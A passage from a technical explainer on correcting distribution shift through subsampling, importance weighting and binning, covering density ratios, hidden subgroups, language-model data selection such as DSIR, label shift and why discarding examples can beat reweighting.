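| 1,000 | 457 | 343 | 200 | 0.2 | 941 |
| 2,000 | 1,029 | 771 | 200 | 0.4 | 1,385 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 800 | 200 | 0.7 | 1,624 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 800 | 200 | 1.0 | 1,723 |

When estimating a loss, using a larger unweighted subset that doesn't match the test mix often adds more error than it removes. The classifier that mislabels 10% of indoor and daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones has an error rate of 16% on the test mix. Its expected error rate on the subset of 1,000 is 14%, because that subset has too few night-time photographs. The standard error falls from about 1.4 points to 1.1, which doesn't make up for a bias of 2 points. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most half the L1 error.

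Combining subsampling with mild weights looks better. A weighted subset of 4,000 has 94% of the effective sample size of the full weighted set and needs 40% of the storage and computation. A later section discusses whether a partial correction without weights can be good for training.

### Density ratios with no upper limit

With continuous inputs, M may be infinite. Suppose one input, the number of hours since a camera last detected movement, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 in training and 2 at test time. The densities are e^(−x) and ½e^(−x/2), so the density ratio is w(x) = ½e^(x/2), which grows without limit. The n/M rule then allows no exact match, and the training average of w² is infinite, so the formula for the effective sample size gives zero.

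An approximate match is still easy. If we keep a fraction m/n of a large training set, the density at any x can rise by a factor of at most c = n/m. Inputs whose test-to-training density ratio is above c have a test share of 1/(2c) and a training share of 1/(4c²). Even if we keep all of them, their share of the subset is only c · 1/(4c²) = 1/(4c), which is 1/(4c) short of their test share. The smallest L1 error is twice this shortfall, or 1/(2c) = m/(2n). Keeping 1,000 examples out of 10,000 gives an error of only 0.05.

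Block and Polyanskiy study the general version of this problem, which is how many training examples we need to pick one whose distribution is within a total variation distance ε of the test distribution. Their method ignores all examples with a ratio above some cap and applies ordinary rejection sampling to the rest. The error is at most the test share above the cap plus the chance of keeping nothing. For the camera's waiting times, a cap of 100 excludes 0.5% of the test distribution, and about 530 examples reduce the chance of keeping nothing to 0.5%. So 530 examples are enough for ε = 0.01.

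How the required number grows depends on how we measure the mismatch between the two distributions. Up to logarithmic factors, their results are as follows:

- If we know the chi-squared divergence, about χ²/ε examples suffice.
- If we know only the KL divergence, the test average of log w, the number rises to about exp(KL/ε).
- If we know only the total variation distance between the two distributions, no number of examples guarantees an arbitrarily close match, because part of the test distribution may have no training support.

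They also prove that no other way of picking an example can do much better in the worst case. Suppose a bin has a training share of ε/n and a test share of 2ε. The chance that any of the n training examples comes from this bin is at most ε. So under any rule, the picked example comes from the bin with probability at most ε, which is at least ε below the bin's test share.

These are worst-case figures and can be far too high for a particular pair of distributions. The KL divergence for the waiting times is about 0.31, so exp(KL/ε) is about 2 × 10¹³ at ε = 0.01, but 530 examples are enough.

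In practice, it is also better to keep the examples above the cap, which the proof leaves out. If we dropped the night-time bin from the three-bin example, the largest subset with the right ratio of indoor to daytime photographs would have 1,867 examples and an L1 error of 0.6. The subset that keeps all the night-time photographs has 2,000 examples and an error of 0.4.

A training set needs many examples, so Block and Polyanskiy divide the data into groups, pick one example from each, and ask how accurately these examples estimate the losses of all the models in a class at once. This is closer to what training requires, since training compares many models on the same data. For an accuracy of ε, their bounds for rejection sampling and weighting both grow as χ²/ε³. They consider their analysis of rejection sampling essentially tight, but the one for weighting may be loose. For some classes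 of models, an earlier bound by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri already favours weighting. The theory therefore shows that discarding examples can have a guarantee of the same order as weighting them, but not that it is as good.

### Ratios known only up to a constant

Sometimes we have a score for each input that is proportional to the density ratio, but we don't know the constant of proportionality. Rejection sampling still works if we know the maximum score, because the constant cancels when we divide each score by the maximum. To turn the scores into density ratios, we need the constant, called the partition function, which is the average score over the training distribution.

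Block and Shetty (2026) prove in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* that estimating this constant takes more examples than drawing one from approximately the right distribution. Suppose the density ratio exceeds C on at most about a fraction ε of the test distribution. Then about C · log(1/ε) training examples are enough to draw one example from a distribution within total variation distance ε of the test distribution. Estimating the constant to within a relative error of ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε² examples, even when the density ratio has a small upper bound.

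In the three-bin example, rejection sampling keeps one photograph in 15, so the chance of keeping none out of 67 is just under 1%. Estimating the constant to a standard error of 1% by averaging the scores takes (5.80 − 1)/0.01² ≈ 48,000 photographs. The estimate needs more photographs because the average score depends on the whole range of ratios, while drawing an example depends on the test share above a single cap.

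A subset doesn't necessarily give better estimates of test losses than weighting does. One correctly distributed photograph is a very small sample, and we would again need thousands to estimate an average loss to within 1%.

### How many examples weighting needs

In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) argue that variance is a poor guide to the required sample size when the density ratios w differ by orders of magnitude. They show that about exp(KL) examples are necessary and sufficient if log w stays close to its average for most test examples.

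To see why, suppose that nearly all test examples have a density ratio w close to some large number R. Such inputs make up about 1/R of the training data. A training sample much smaller than R will probably contain none of them, so its weights will average close to 0 instead of 1, while a sample much larger than R will contain many. The KL divergence is the average of log w over test examples, which here is close to log R, so R is about exp(KL).

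One of their examples uses two binomial distributions, which we can treat as a problem about bins. Suppose each input has 100 independent yes-or-no traits, each present in half of the training examples and three quarters of the test examples. Then exp(KL) is about 480,000, while the average of w² is about 4.9 billion, so a sample size based on variance would be thousands of times larger than one based on exp(KL). But 480,000 is only the middle of a wide range, because w typically varies between test examples by a factor of about 100 in either direction.

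Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, consider estimating the probability of a rare event in a sequence of ever harder problems. They prove that the relative error of the weighted estimate tends to zero if and only if the density ratio of a random test example, divided by n, tends to zero. The result covers the average weight as a special case. In the example with 100 traits, about half of all test examples have a ratio above 480,000, so a sample of that size is still too small. The sample size n should be well above the ratios of nearly all test examples.

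For the waiting times, by contrast, an infinite variance does little harm. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error stays moderate. With 10,000 waiting times, Chatterjee and Diaconis's bound on the average absolute error is about 0.24 times the root-mean-square loss at test time. They didn't try to make the bound tight, so the true error may be much smaller.

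For the three bins, exp(KL) is only about 2.4, so 10,000 photographs are plenty for weighting to work at all. The effective sample size of 1,723 is a better guide to precision than exp(KL).

Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging the accuracy of weighting by a variance computed from the same sample. If that sample happens to have no examples with very large weights, the weights vary too little, and an effective sample size computed from them is too high. When we know the test shares, we can catch this by checking that the weights average 1. If a bin is empty, the average falls short of 1 by that bin's test share.

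### When the test shares are estimates

So far we have assumed that the test shares are exact. We usually estimate them by sorting k test examples into bins, which requires no class labels unless the bins depend on the class. We know the training shares exactly because we can count the training examples in every bin.

The estimated share of bin b has a standard error of √(p*_b(1 − p*_b)/k). For 100 test photographs, that is about 0.05 in each of the three bins. The expected L1 error is about 0.11 for 100 photographs and 0.04 for 1,000. On average, this error adds at most that much to any mismatch we have already accepted. With more bins, the same test sample gives a larger total error.

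An error in the estimated night-time share also changes the size of the exact subset, because the night-time bin is the limiting one. With 100 test photographs, an estimate one standard error too low is 0.254 and gives a subset of 787 examples, while an estimate one standard error too high is 0.346 and gives 578. The larger subset comes only from underestimating the share of the rarest photographs, so its size isn't a sign of a better match.

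The effect on an estimated loss depends on how much the bins differ. If L_b is the average loss in bin b and L is the average over the test mix, the uncertain shares add a variance of about

(1/k) · Σ p*_b · (L_b − L)²

For the classifier with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30%, the sum is 0.0084. With exact shares, weighting gave a standard error of 1.03 points. Estimating the shares raises it to about 1.39 points with 100 test photographs, but only to 1.07 with 1,000.

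## How finely should the data be divided into bins?

So far we have assumed that the training photographs in each bin resemble the test photographs in that bin. This assumption is more plausible for narrow bins than for wide ones, because outdoor photographs taken at night have more in common than outdoor photographs in general. But narrow bins contain fewer examples, and some contain none.

To measure what wide bins leave uncorrected, take a fixed classifier and a subset that matches the test mix exactly. Let L_b be the classifier's expected loss on training examples from bin b, and L*_b its expected loss on test examples from the same bin. Its test loss then differs from its expected loss on the subset by

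Σ p*_b · (L*_b − L_b)

Each term is a bin's test share times the change in expected loss within that bin. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a small total for one classifier doesn't guarantee a small total for another.

### A subtype hidden in a matched bin

Suppose we know which photographs were taken outdoors but not which were taken at night. The training set has 9,000 indoor and 1,000 outdoor photographs, and 60% of the test photographs are outdoor. A training subset that is 40% indoor and 60% outdoor matches the test mix exactly. But only a fifth of the outdoor training photographs were taken at night, compared with half of the outdoor test photographs.

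As before, the classifier mislabels 10% of indoor and daytime photographs and 30% of night-time ones.

| Bin | Test share | Error rate in the subset | Error rate at test time | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Outdoor | 60% | 14% | 20% | 3.6 points |

The error rate estimated from the matched subset is 12.4%, but the true rate is 16%. If we could see the hidden bin, the L1 distance would be 0.36 instead of 0.

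The two-bin match has a bias of 3.6 points, which outweighs its advantages over the three-bin match. Its largest exact subset has 1,667 photographs instead of 667, and with weighting, the standard error of the estimated error rate is 0.67 points instead of 1.03.

Whenever we merge bins, surpluses and shortfalls can cancel, so the L1 distance can only fall or stay the same. The largest density ratio M can't rise either, because a merged bin's ratio is an average of its parts' ratios, weighted by their training shares. Merging can also hide missing subtypes. If the training set had no night-time photographs, the missing mass δ would be 0.3 with three bins but 0 with two. With a single bin, every training set matches every test set, so we can't choose between partitions by looking for the smallest mismatch.

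### How quickly the cells multiply

Dividing each of d features into four intervals gives 4^d cells. For the table, we assume that 10,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs come from one distribution that gives every cell an equal share, so there is no shift to correct. The last column gives the expected L1 error if we estimate the test shares from the 1,000 test photographs.

| Features | Cells | Training photographs per cell | Test share in empty cells | L1 error of the estimated test shares |
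|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 625 | 0% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 256 | 39 | 0% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2.4 | 9% | 1.57 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.15 | 86% | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.01 | 99% | 2.00 |

With eight features, 86% of the test distribution appears to lack training support, even though the training and test populations are identical. Real features are usually correlated, so real data occupy fewer cells and the problem starts at a higher number of features.

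We can estimate how the best bin width depends on the number of features, d. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into intervals of width h, which gives h^(−d) bins. If the density ratio varies smoothly, the mismatch within the bins is at most proportional to h. The L1 error of bin shares estimated from k test examples is roughly √(h^(−d)/k). The two errors balance when h is proportional to k^(−1/(d+2)). Halving both then takes 2^(d+2) times as many test examples, which is 8 times as many for one feature and 4,096 times for ten.

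So practical methods bin on a few chosen variables, or on clusters or features that summarise many variables, instead of using a full grid.

### Groups that people have labelled

Labelled groups are the simplest bins. They are usually few and large, and their test shares are often easy to find because the groups have a meaning outside the data set.

Even a division into four labelled groups can be too fine for a small data set. *ProME*, a method described below, fits the last layer of a network to data in which every group has equal weight. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has only 56 images, its worst-group accuracy is 73.8% when it fits this layer to the training images and 92.5% when it uses separate validation images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group is about 25 times as large, the figures are 87.6% and 89.4%. Some of the difference may arise because the rest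 of the network has already adapted to the training images.

The bigger weakness of labelled groups is that the labels may miss the distinction that matters. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem hidden stratification. It cites a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and does much worse on patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the patients without one are those who still need a diagnosis.

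They found another case in photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions in the data set are pictured with a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. The AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random malignant lesion a higher score than a random benign one, was 0.957 overall. It was 0.922 when the benign lesions were limited to those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. Bins for "patch" and "no patch" would still have mixed the biopsied lesions with easier ones.

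### Clusters of a model's features

GEORGE, the method that Sohoni and colleagues propose, looks for such subtypes without labels. It has four steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the class labels.
2. Take the features that the network computes just before its final layer, and compress them to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the examples of each class separately.
4. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

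The features are a sensible place to look for subtypes because a network's answer depends only on them. If the network makes more errors on one subtype of a class than on another, the two must differ in their features. A retrained network might have different error rates on subtypes that the current features don't distinguish.

Choosing the number of clusters raises the same dilemma. Common algorithms such as k-means often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subtypes with the most errors. Using many more clusters produced spurious ones, which made the measured worst-cluster accuracy too low and unstable. GEORGE therefore chooses the number automatically, splits the clusters further, and keeps only the small pieces that look well separated.

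The next table gives the precision and recall of the best-matching cluster for several subtypes. Precision is the fraction of the cluster that belongs to the subtype, and recall is the fraction of the subtype that falls in the cluster. At least 80% of the runs reached these values. The last column, calculated from them, shows what the subtype's share of its class would be if we drew half of the class from that cluster and half from the rest.

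| Subtype | Original share of its class | Precision | Recall | Share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 10% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Blond men, pretrained features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 48% |

Balancing the clusters would barely change the share of men among the blond portraits, because most of the portraits in the "blond men" cluster are of women. If the clusters were formed using features from a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, balancing them would bring the share close to one half.

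GEORGE's accuracy on CelebA also depended on which features it used. Ordinary training gave 40.3% on the worst subtype, and GEORGE raised this to 53.7% with the network's own features and 87.3% with pretrained ones. Group DRO with the true labels reached 89.3%. On the other three data sets, however, the network's own features worked better than pretrained ones. On Waterbirds, the network's own features raised worst-subtype accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%.

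Impure clusters also overstate a model's accuracy on its worst subtype. After ordinary training on Waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% overall and 76.8% in the worst cluster, but 63.3% in the worst true subtype. Even so, the gap between the overall and worst-cluster accuracy was a useful warning. In the skin-lesion data, 70% of the runs produced a cluster in which at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, which the patch labels didn't record. But training on these clusters didn't improve the AUROC.

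*ProME* uses only two bins. It averages each class's features to get a prototype, then calculates each example's margin, which is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's. It puts the half of the examples with the lowest margins in one bin and the rest in the other. Training then penalises differences in loss between the two bins.

In a plotted sample of Waterbirds test images, birds on the "wrong" background make up 68% of the low-margin bin and 1% of the other. But two bins of equal size can't isolate a rare subtype. Only about 5% of the training images show a bird on the wrong background, so even with a perfect ranking, they would make up only about 10% of the low-margin bin.

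*ProME* also proves a guarantee that depends on how well the bins fit the true groups. If every group is within a total variation distance ρ of some bin, the error rate in the worst group is at most ρ higher than in the worst bin. The experiments don't estimate ρ, but on Waterbirds it must be at least 1/2. The four groups have no images in common, so with only two bins, at least two groups must be matched to the same bin, and that bin must be at least 1/2 away from one of them. The guarantee therefore allows the error rate in the worst group to be at least 50 percentage points higher than in the worst bin.

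In practice, *ProME* does much better than that. Its worst-group accuracy averages 87.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels, although the figures for the earlier methods come from their own papers. The bins may explain little of this, because *ProME* refits the last layer after training, using validation images with group labels. Across four variants of the training stage on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 69% to 81% before refitting and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. One variant had no penalty, so the bins had almost no effect on its training, but it still reached 90.7% after refitting. On Waterbirds, then, refitting with a modest set of group labels made the choice of inferred bins matter very little.

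### Word counts for text

Language models train on text collections so large that nobody can label them by subgroup, but we often have a small sample of the text on which the model should do well. *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSIR, a method that selects passages from a large collection to resemble such a sample.

DSIR lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words in a passage, and assigns each to one of 10,000 buckets with a hash function, which is a fixed but effectively arbitrary rule. Let z_j be the number of a passage's entries in bucket j, and let g*_j and g_j be that bucket's overall share of entries in the target sample and in the large collection. The logarithm of the passage's density ratio is then estimated as

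log w = Σ z_j · log(g*_j / g_j)

A passage has entries in many of the 10,000 buckets at once, so the buckets are not bins. If each possible combination of counts were a bin, almost all of the bins would be empty. DSIR avoids this by treating the entries as independent, so it estimates only 10,000 shares in each data set. Real words aren't independent, so w can be far from the true density ratio.

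DSIR resamples passages without replacement, with probabilities proportional to w. To do this efficiently, it adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each log w and keeps the passages with the highest totals. Drawing without replacement only approximates the target mix, as the previous section explained.

Xie and colleagues tested DSIR by continuing to train the language model RoBERTa on 25 million passages selected for each of eight classification tasks. The average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 83.8 with DSIR, 82.6 with randomly selected passages, and 83.5 with text chosen by experts. They also used DSIR to select data for training a model from scratch, with Wikipedia and books as the target. This model scored 82.3% on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with 80.3% for random selection. Keeping only the passages with the highest density ratios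 gave 81.4%, which suggests that matching the whole distribution helps more than collecting its most typical members.

Across eight selection methods, the closer a method brought the bucket shares to the target's, as measured by KL divergence, the better its F1 score tended to be (correlation 0.82). The choice of target also mattered, since the average score fell by 6% when Xie and colleagues gave each task the passages selected for the least suitable of the other tasks.

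Xie and colleagues acknowledge that word counts capture only superficial overlap. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out another weakness, which comes from adding up the scores. The log ratios are negative on average over ordinary text from the collection, so longer documents tend to get lower totals. If the average were −0.1 per entry, a typical document with 200 entries would score −20 and one with 1,000 entries would score −100, making the shorter one e^80 times as likely to be drawn first. Dividing by the number of entries reduces this bias. Xie and colleagues mostly avoided it by using passages of about the same length.

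Other successors replace word counts with clusters, which are bins in the ordinary sense. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*, clustered C4, a large collection of web text, and drew from the clusters in the proportions found in a target sample. For questions and answers from Stack Exchange, they report the share of the text in the most common cluster. Comparing this with the largest cluster in C4 gives a lower limit on the density ratio M, and so an upper limit on an exact match without repetition:

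| Number of clusters | Stack Exchange text in its most common cluster | C4 text in its largest cluster | Largest exact match, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 32% | 34% of C4 |
| 64 | 78% | 4% | 6% of C4 |
| 1,024 | 31% | under 0.5% | 1.6% of C4 |

Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024) tried far more clusters in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*. They split over 30 trillion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one) into short passages and grouped them into 64, 4,096, about 260,000 or 16.7 million clusters. With 260,000 clusters, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 71.3% on a set of easy science questions and from 30.1% to 33.4% on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions.

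About 260,000 clusters worked best in most of Grangier and colleagues' experiments. With 16.7 million, the model predicted the MMLU questions used to set the cluster frequencies better than unseen ones, which didn't happen with fewer clusters. The target samples for these question sets had at most 2 million tokens, so most of the 16.7 million clusters can't have contained any target text. The training passages were repeated only about twice on average, too little to explain the worse result. Repetition became a problem when they cut the web text to 120 billion tokens. The average passage then appeared 22.5 times, and the method stopped helping partway through training.

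Grangier and colleagues also checked whether web passages and exam questions in the same cluster are equally hard to predict, as the within-bin assumption requires. They found that the assumption doesn't hold, since the loss on the reweighted web text predicted the loss on MMLU poorly. Matching still improved the model. They explain that training needs only a weaker condition, which is that changes to the model that help with a cluster's web passages also tend to help with the target texts in that cluster.

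More recent methods use the target sample differently. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) clusters the target text and uses the cluster centres to guide selection. *CRAFT* (2026), which selects sentence pairs for training translation models, does not use exact matching.

### When the same inputs get different labels

Expected loss within a bin can change at test time either because the bin contains a different mix of inputs, as in the outdoor bin, or because the same inputs have different labels. Narrower bins help only with changes in the mix of inputs.

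Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied how common changed labels are in tables of census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of populations, such as two US states, between which a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Using Cai and colleagues' decomposition, they attribute most of the fall to changed labels in at least 80% of the pairs. Because all these pairs had large losses, we can't infer from this result how often labels change in general. Liu and colleagues expect changed labels to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

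One of their models predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 10.3 points lower in Puerto Rico than in California, where it was trained, and 89% of the loss came from changed labels. They also created an artificial shift by reversing an 80/20 split between younger and older Californians. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, but none of the loss came from changed labels.

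No subsample chosen by its inputs could have repaired the model for Puerto Rico. If the decision to keep an example depends only on its input x, then by Bayes' rule

P(y | x, kept) = P(kept | x, y) · P(y | x) / P(kept | x) = P(y | x)

Suppose that 70% of Californians with a certain age, education and occupation earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of Puerto Ricans with the same profile. However many of these Californians we keep, about 70% will be high earners, unless we also select by income. From 1,000 of them, we could keep all 300 low earners and 129 of the 700 high earners to get a share of 30%. But we would need income data from Puerto Rico to know the right share for each profile.

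A change in labels may be due to a hidden subtype. Suppose that in both places, 80% of people with this profile who speak English well are high earners, compared with 20% of the others. If five sixths of the Californians speak English well but only one sixth of the Puerto Ricans do, then 70% of the Californians and 30% of the Puerto Ricans are high earners. Dividing the other variables more finely does not help, but if we record how well people speak English, we can bin on that too, and the within-bin assumption holds again.

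Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the census data, and the loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Adding the same variable did not significantly change the loss between California and South Dakota, so the right variable to add depends on the test population.

Liu and colleagues also tested methods for unbalanced data, including one that subsamples every group to the same size. With groups defined by sex, or by hour of the day for the traffic data, these methods did no better overall than the standard decision-tree method they were built on. Collecting labels from the test population was more useful. They chose where to collect labels by training one model on each population and looking for inputs on which the two models disagreed. For Puerto Rico, these were mainly college-educated people in fields such as business and education.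 Adding 250 labelled Puerto Ricans from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random.

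## Why might discarding examples work better than reweighting them?

Weighting makes better use of the data than discarding when we estimate the loss of a fixed classifier. In the camera example, weighting gives an effective sample size of 1,723, while discarding gives 667. But training a neural network on a subset often works better than training it with weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained wide networks to recognise blond hair in the CelebA portraits. The networks mislabelled more than 60% of their worst group when trained with group weights, but 15.1% when trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the portraits.

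### What happens to weights when a model fits every example

A straight line fitted to points on a curve has to miss some of them, and the weights determine which ones. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, contrast this with large neural networks, which can label every training example correctly. Such a network doesn't have to trade one example's error against another's.

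To see what the weights still do, take a linear classifier that separates the two classes perfectly. Let mᵢ be the distance of example i from the boundary, and let R be the overall size of the classifier's coefficients. The cross-entropy loss of an example far on the correct side is about exp(−R · mᵢ). With a weight wᵢ it becomes

wᵢ · exp(−R · mᵢ) = exp(−R · (mᵢ − (log wᵢ)/R))

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by 2.2/R. Larger coefficients always reduce the loss of a classifier that makes no errors, so R keeps growing during training. The shift is 0.22 when R is 10 and 0.002 when R is 1,000.

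In the limit, only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and training pushes the boundary as far from them as possible, producing the maximum-margin classifier. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that gradient descent approaches this classifier whatever the weights are. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of an example, and copies at the same point don't change which boundary is farthest from the data. Deleting examples can change it, because the deleted examples may include some of the closest.

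Byrd and Lipton tested the effect of reweighting on networks that distinguish cats from dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and that number. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, about as many as when only the random starting point differed (78%). Subsampling one of the classes did change the predictions.

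The effect of reweighting can take a long time to fade. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the predictions of the most strongly weighted BERT models took over 100 passes to settle. The maximum-margin argument is therefore weak evidence about a model trained only briefly.

### How many examples the model has to memorise

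The argument so far explains only why weights may not help. Sagawa and colleagues explain why a smaller data set should give a better boundary by counting the examples that a model must memorise.

In their theoretical model, each input has a core feature, which has the same relation to the label in every group, and a misleading feature, which agrees with the label only in the majority groups. Each input also has a very large number of noise features, which a classifier can use to memorise one training example without affecting its answers on others.

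Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples come from minority groups. The misleading feature is very precise, while the core feature is noisy and points to the wrong label for 16% of examples.

| | All 3,000 examples | Balanced subset of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to memorise when using the misleading feature | 300 | 300 |
| Examples to memorise when using the core feature | 480 | 96 |

Memorising an example requires extra coefficients, and the maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest coefficients that separate the data. The classifier therefore tends to use the misleading feature on the full data and the core feature on the subset. Reweighting the examples doesn't change any of these counts. The table is a simplification, since a classifier can combine both features, which the full proof allows for, and must also correct examples that lie too close to the boundary.

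That proof requires at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples to be in the majority groups. A sufficiently large model then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, while a small weighted model without noise features stays below 1/4. In simulations with 90% of examples in the majority groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and large ones levelled off at around 55%. Large models were no longer worse than small ones when Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups or replaced the misleading feature with noise.

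A misleading feature can reduce how much a model needs to memorise, and it can also lower the average loss on the original mix, as in the CelebA example. For ordinary unweighted training, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between lowering this loss and relying less on such a feature.

### Making the weights matter again

If the weights lose their effect because R grows, we can keep R small with early stopping or an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but doesn't penalise large coefficients, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, also restored some of the effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton couldn't fully explain.

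One objection is that the strength of the correction from reweighting depends on the penalty, an unrelated setting. In the linear example, a weight of 9 produces a shift of 0.22 if the penalty holds R at 10, and of 0.44 if it holds R at 5. The density ratio doesn't determine which penalty to choose.

Wang and colleagues blame the shape of the loss instead. Cross-entropy falls exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary. They replace it with a loss that falls only as a power of the distance, such as 1/(R · mᵢ)^α. The weighted loss is then

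Σ wᵢ / (R · mᵢ)^α = R^(−α) · Σ wᵢ / mᵢ^α

R is now a common factor, so the weights influence the boundary however large R becomes.

However, the density ratio may not be the right weight for this loss. Wang and colleagues study a two-class problem with very many features, where the majority class has τ times as many training examples but the classes are equally common at test time. With so many features, examples are almost perpendicular to each other, and each contributes to the classifier roughly in proportion to its distance mᵢ. The maximum-margin classifier makes all these distances about equal, so the majority class contributes τ times as much in total as the minority class.

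If α = 1, minimising Σ wᵢ/mᵢ for a fixed size of classifier makes each distance mᵢ proportional to the cube root of the example's weight wᵢ. For the minority to contribute as much as the majority, each minority example needs τ³ times the weight of a majority example, where τ is the ratio of majority to minority examples. With nine times as many majority examples, each minority example needs 729 times the weight, compared with 9 times under weighting by density ratios.

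With weights close to τ³, the test error is at most exp(−c · (n/τ) · s), where c is a constant and s depends on how well separated the classes are. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe enough. But when τ is large, n/τ is roughly the number of minority examples, so a balanced subset has a guarantee of about the same order. The theory therefore shows that weighting can work in a model that fits every example, but not that it works better than discarding examples.

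Wang and colleagues trained neural networks until they fitted all the data. They found that their weighted loss gave up to 9 points higher accuracy than weighted cross-entropy, and that raising the weights to the power of 3/2 or 2 improved the results further. Ordinary cross-entropy on a balanced subset was also a strong competitor.

### Large weights make training unstable

Weighting can also go wrong in a model that doesn't fit every example. Stochastic gradient descent changes the model after each example or small batch, and a rare example with a large weight causes a large change. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows this effect in a model with a single parameter θ.

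Their first example has two groups, which make up 40% and 60% of the target population but 90% and 10% of the training data. Examples from the first group pull θ towards −1 when θ is below 0 and have no effect otherwise. Examples from the second group pull θ towards 1 when θ is above 0. Since the second group is larger in the target population, θ = 1 gives a lower loss there than θ = −1.

The density ratio of the second group is 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, each of its examples moves θ by 0.5 × 6 = 3 times the distance to 1. This overshoots, leaving θ twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, five such steps give

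1.1 → 0.8 → 1.4 → 0.2 → 2.6 → −2.2

Now θ is below 0, where the second group has no effect, and small steps from the first group take it to −1. With resampling, 60% of the draws come from the second group, and each one moves θ only halfway to 1, so θ settles at 1.

An and colleagues derive the conditions for training to stay near θ = 1. When rearranged, these conditions limit the learning rate to 2 with resampling and 2/w with weighting, where w is the second group's density ratio. The night-time photographs have a ratio of 15, so weighting would lower the limit from 2 to 0.13.

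A smaller learning rate doesn't always solve the problem. In the second example, random fluctuations still drive weighted training away from the better solution at a learning rate of 0.12. Larger batches should help, because they average out some of the fluctuations. In the first example, a batch size of ten is enough to make weighted training stable at a learning rate of 0.5.

These one-parameter problems are unusually favourable to resampling because each group has no influence near the other's solution. An and colleagues also tested the methods on real data. When they predicted which bank customers would open a deposit account, the AUROC was 0.952 with resampling and 0.931 with weighting, even though they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. But in that test they oversampled the rare class, because they expected discarding examples to waste information. Their results favour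 controlling which examples each step uses, which doesn't require discarding any.

### How a large group's extremes move the boundary

A maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples of each class, and a large class usually has more extreme examples than a small one. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, use this fact to explain why subsampling succeeds. They compare subsampling with unweighted training, but the comparison also holds for weighted training once the classifier has reached the maximum margin.

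The paper's simplest case has one feature and two classes, centred at −μ and μ and equally spread out. A boundary at 0 minimizes the error rate of whichever class has the higher one. Training puts the boundary midway between the highest example of the lower class and the lowest example of the upper class.

Suppose the lower class has 10,000 training examples and the upper class has 100. The table shows roughly how far each class's most extreme example lies from the class's centre, for three distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The distance given for n examples is the level that one example in n exceeds on average.

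| Distribution | Extreme of 100 examples | Extreme of 10,000 examples | Shift of the boundary towards the small class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.70 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian | 2.33 | 3.72 | 0.70 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.77 | 6.02 | 1.63 |

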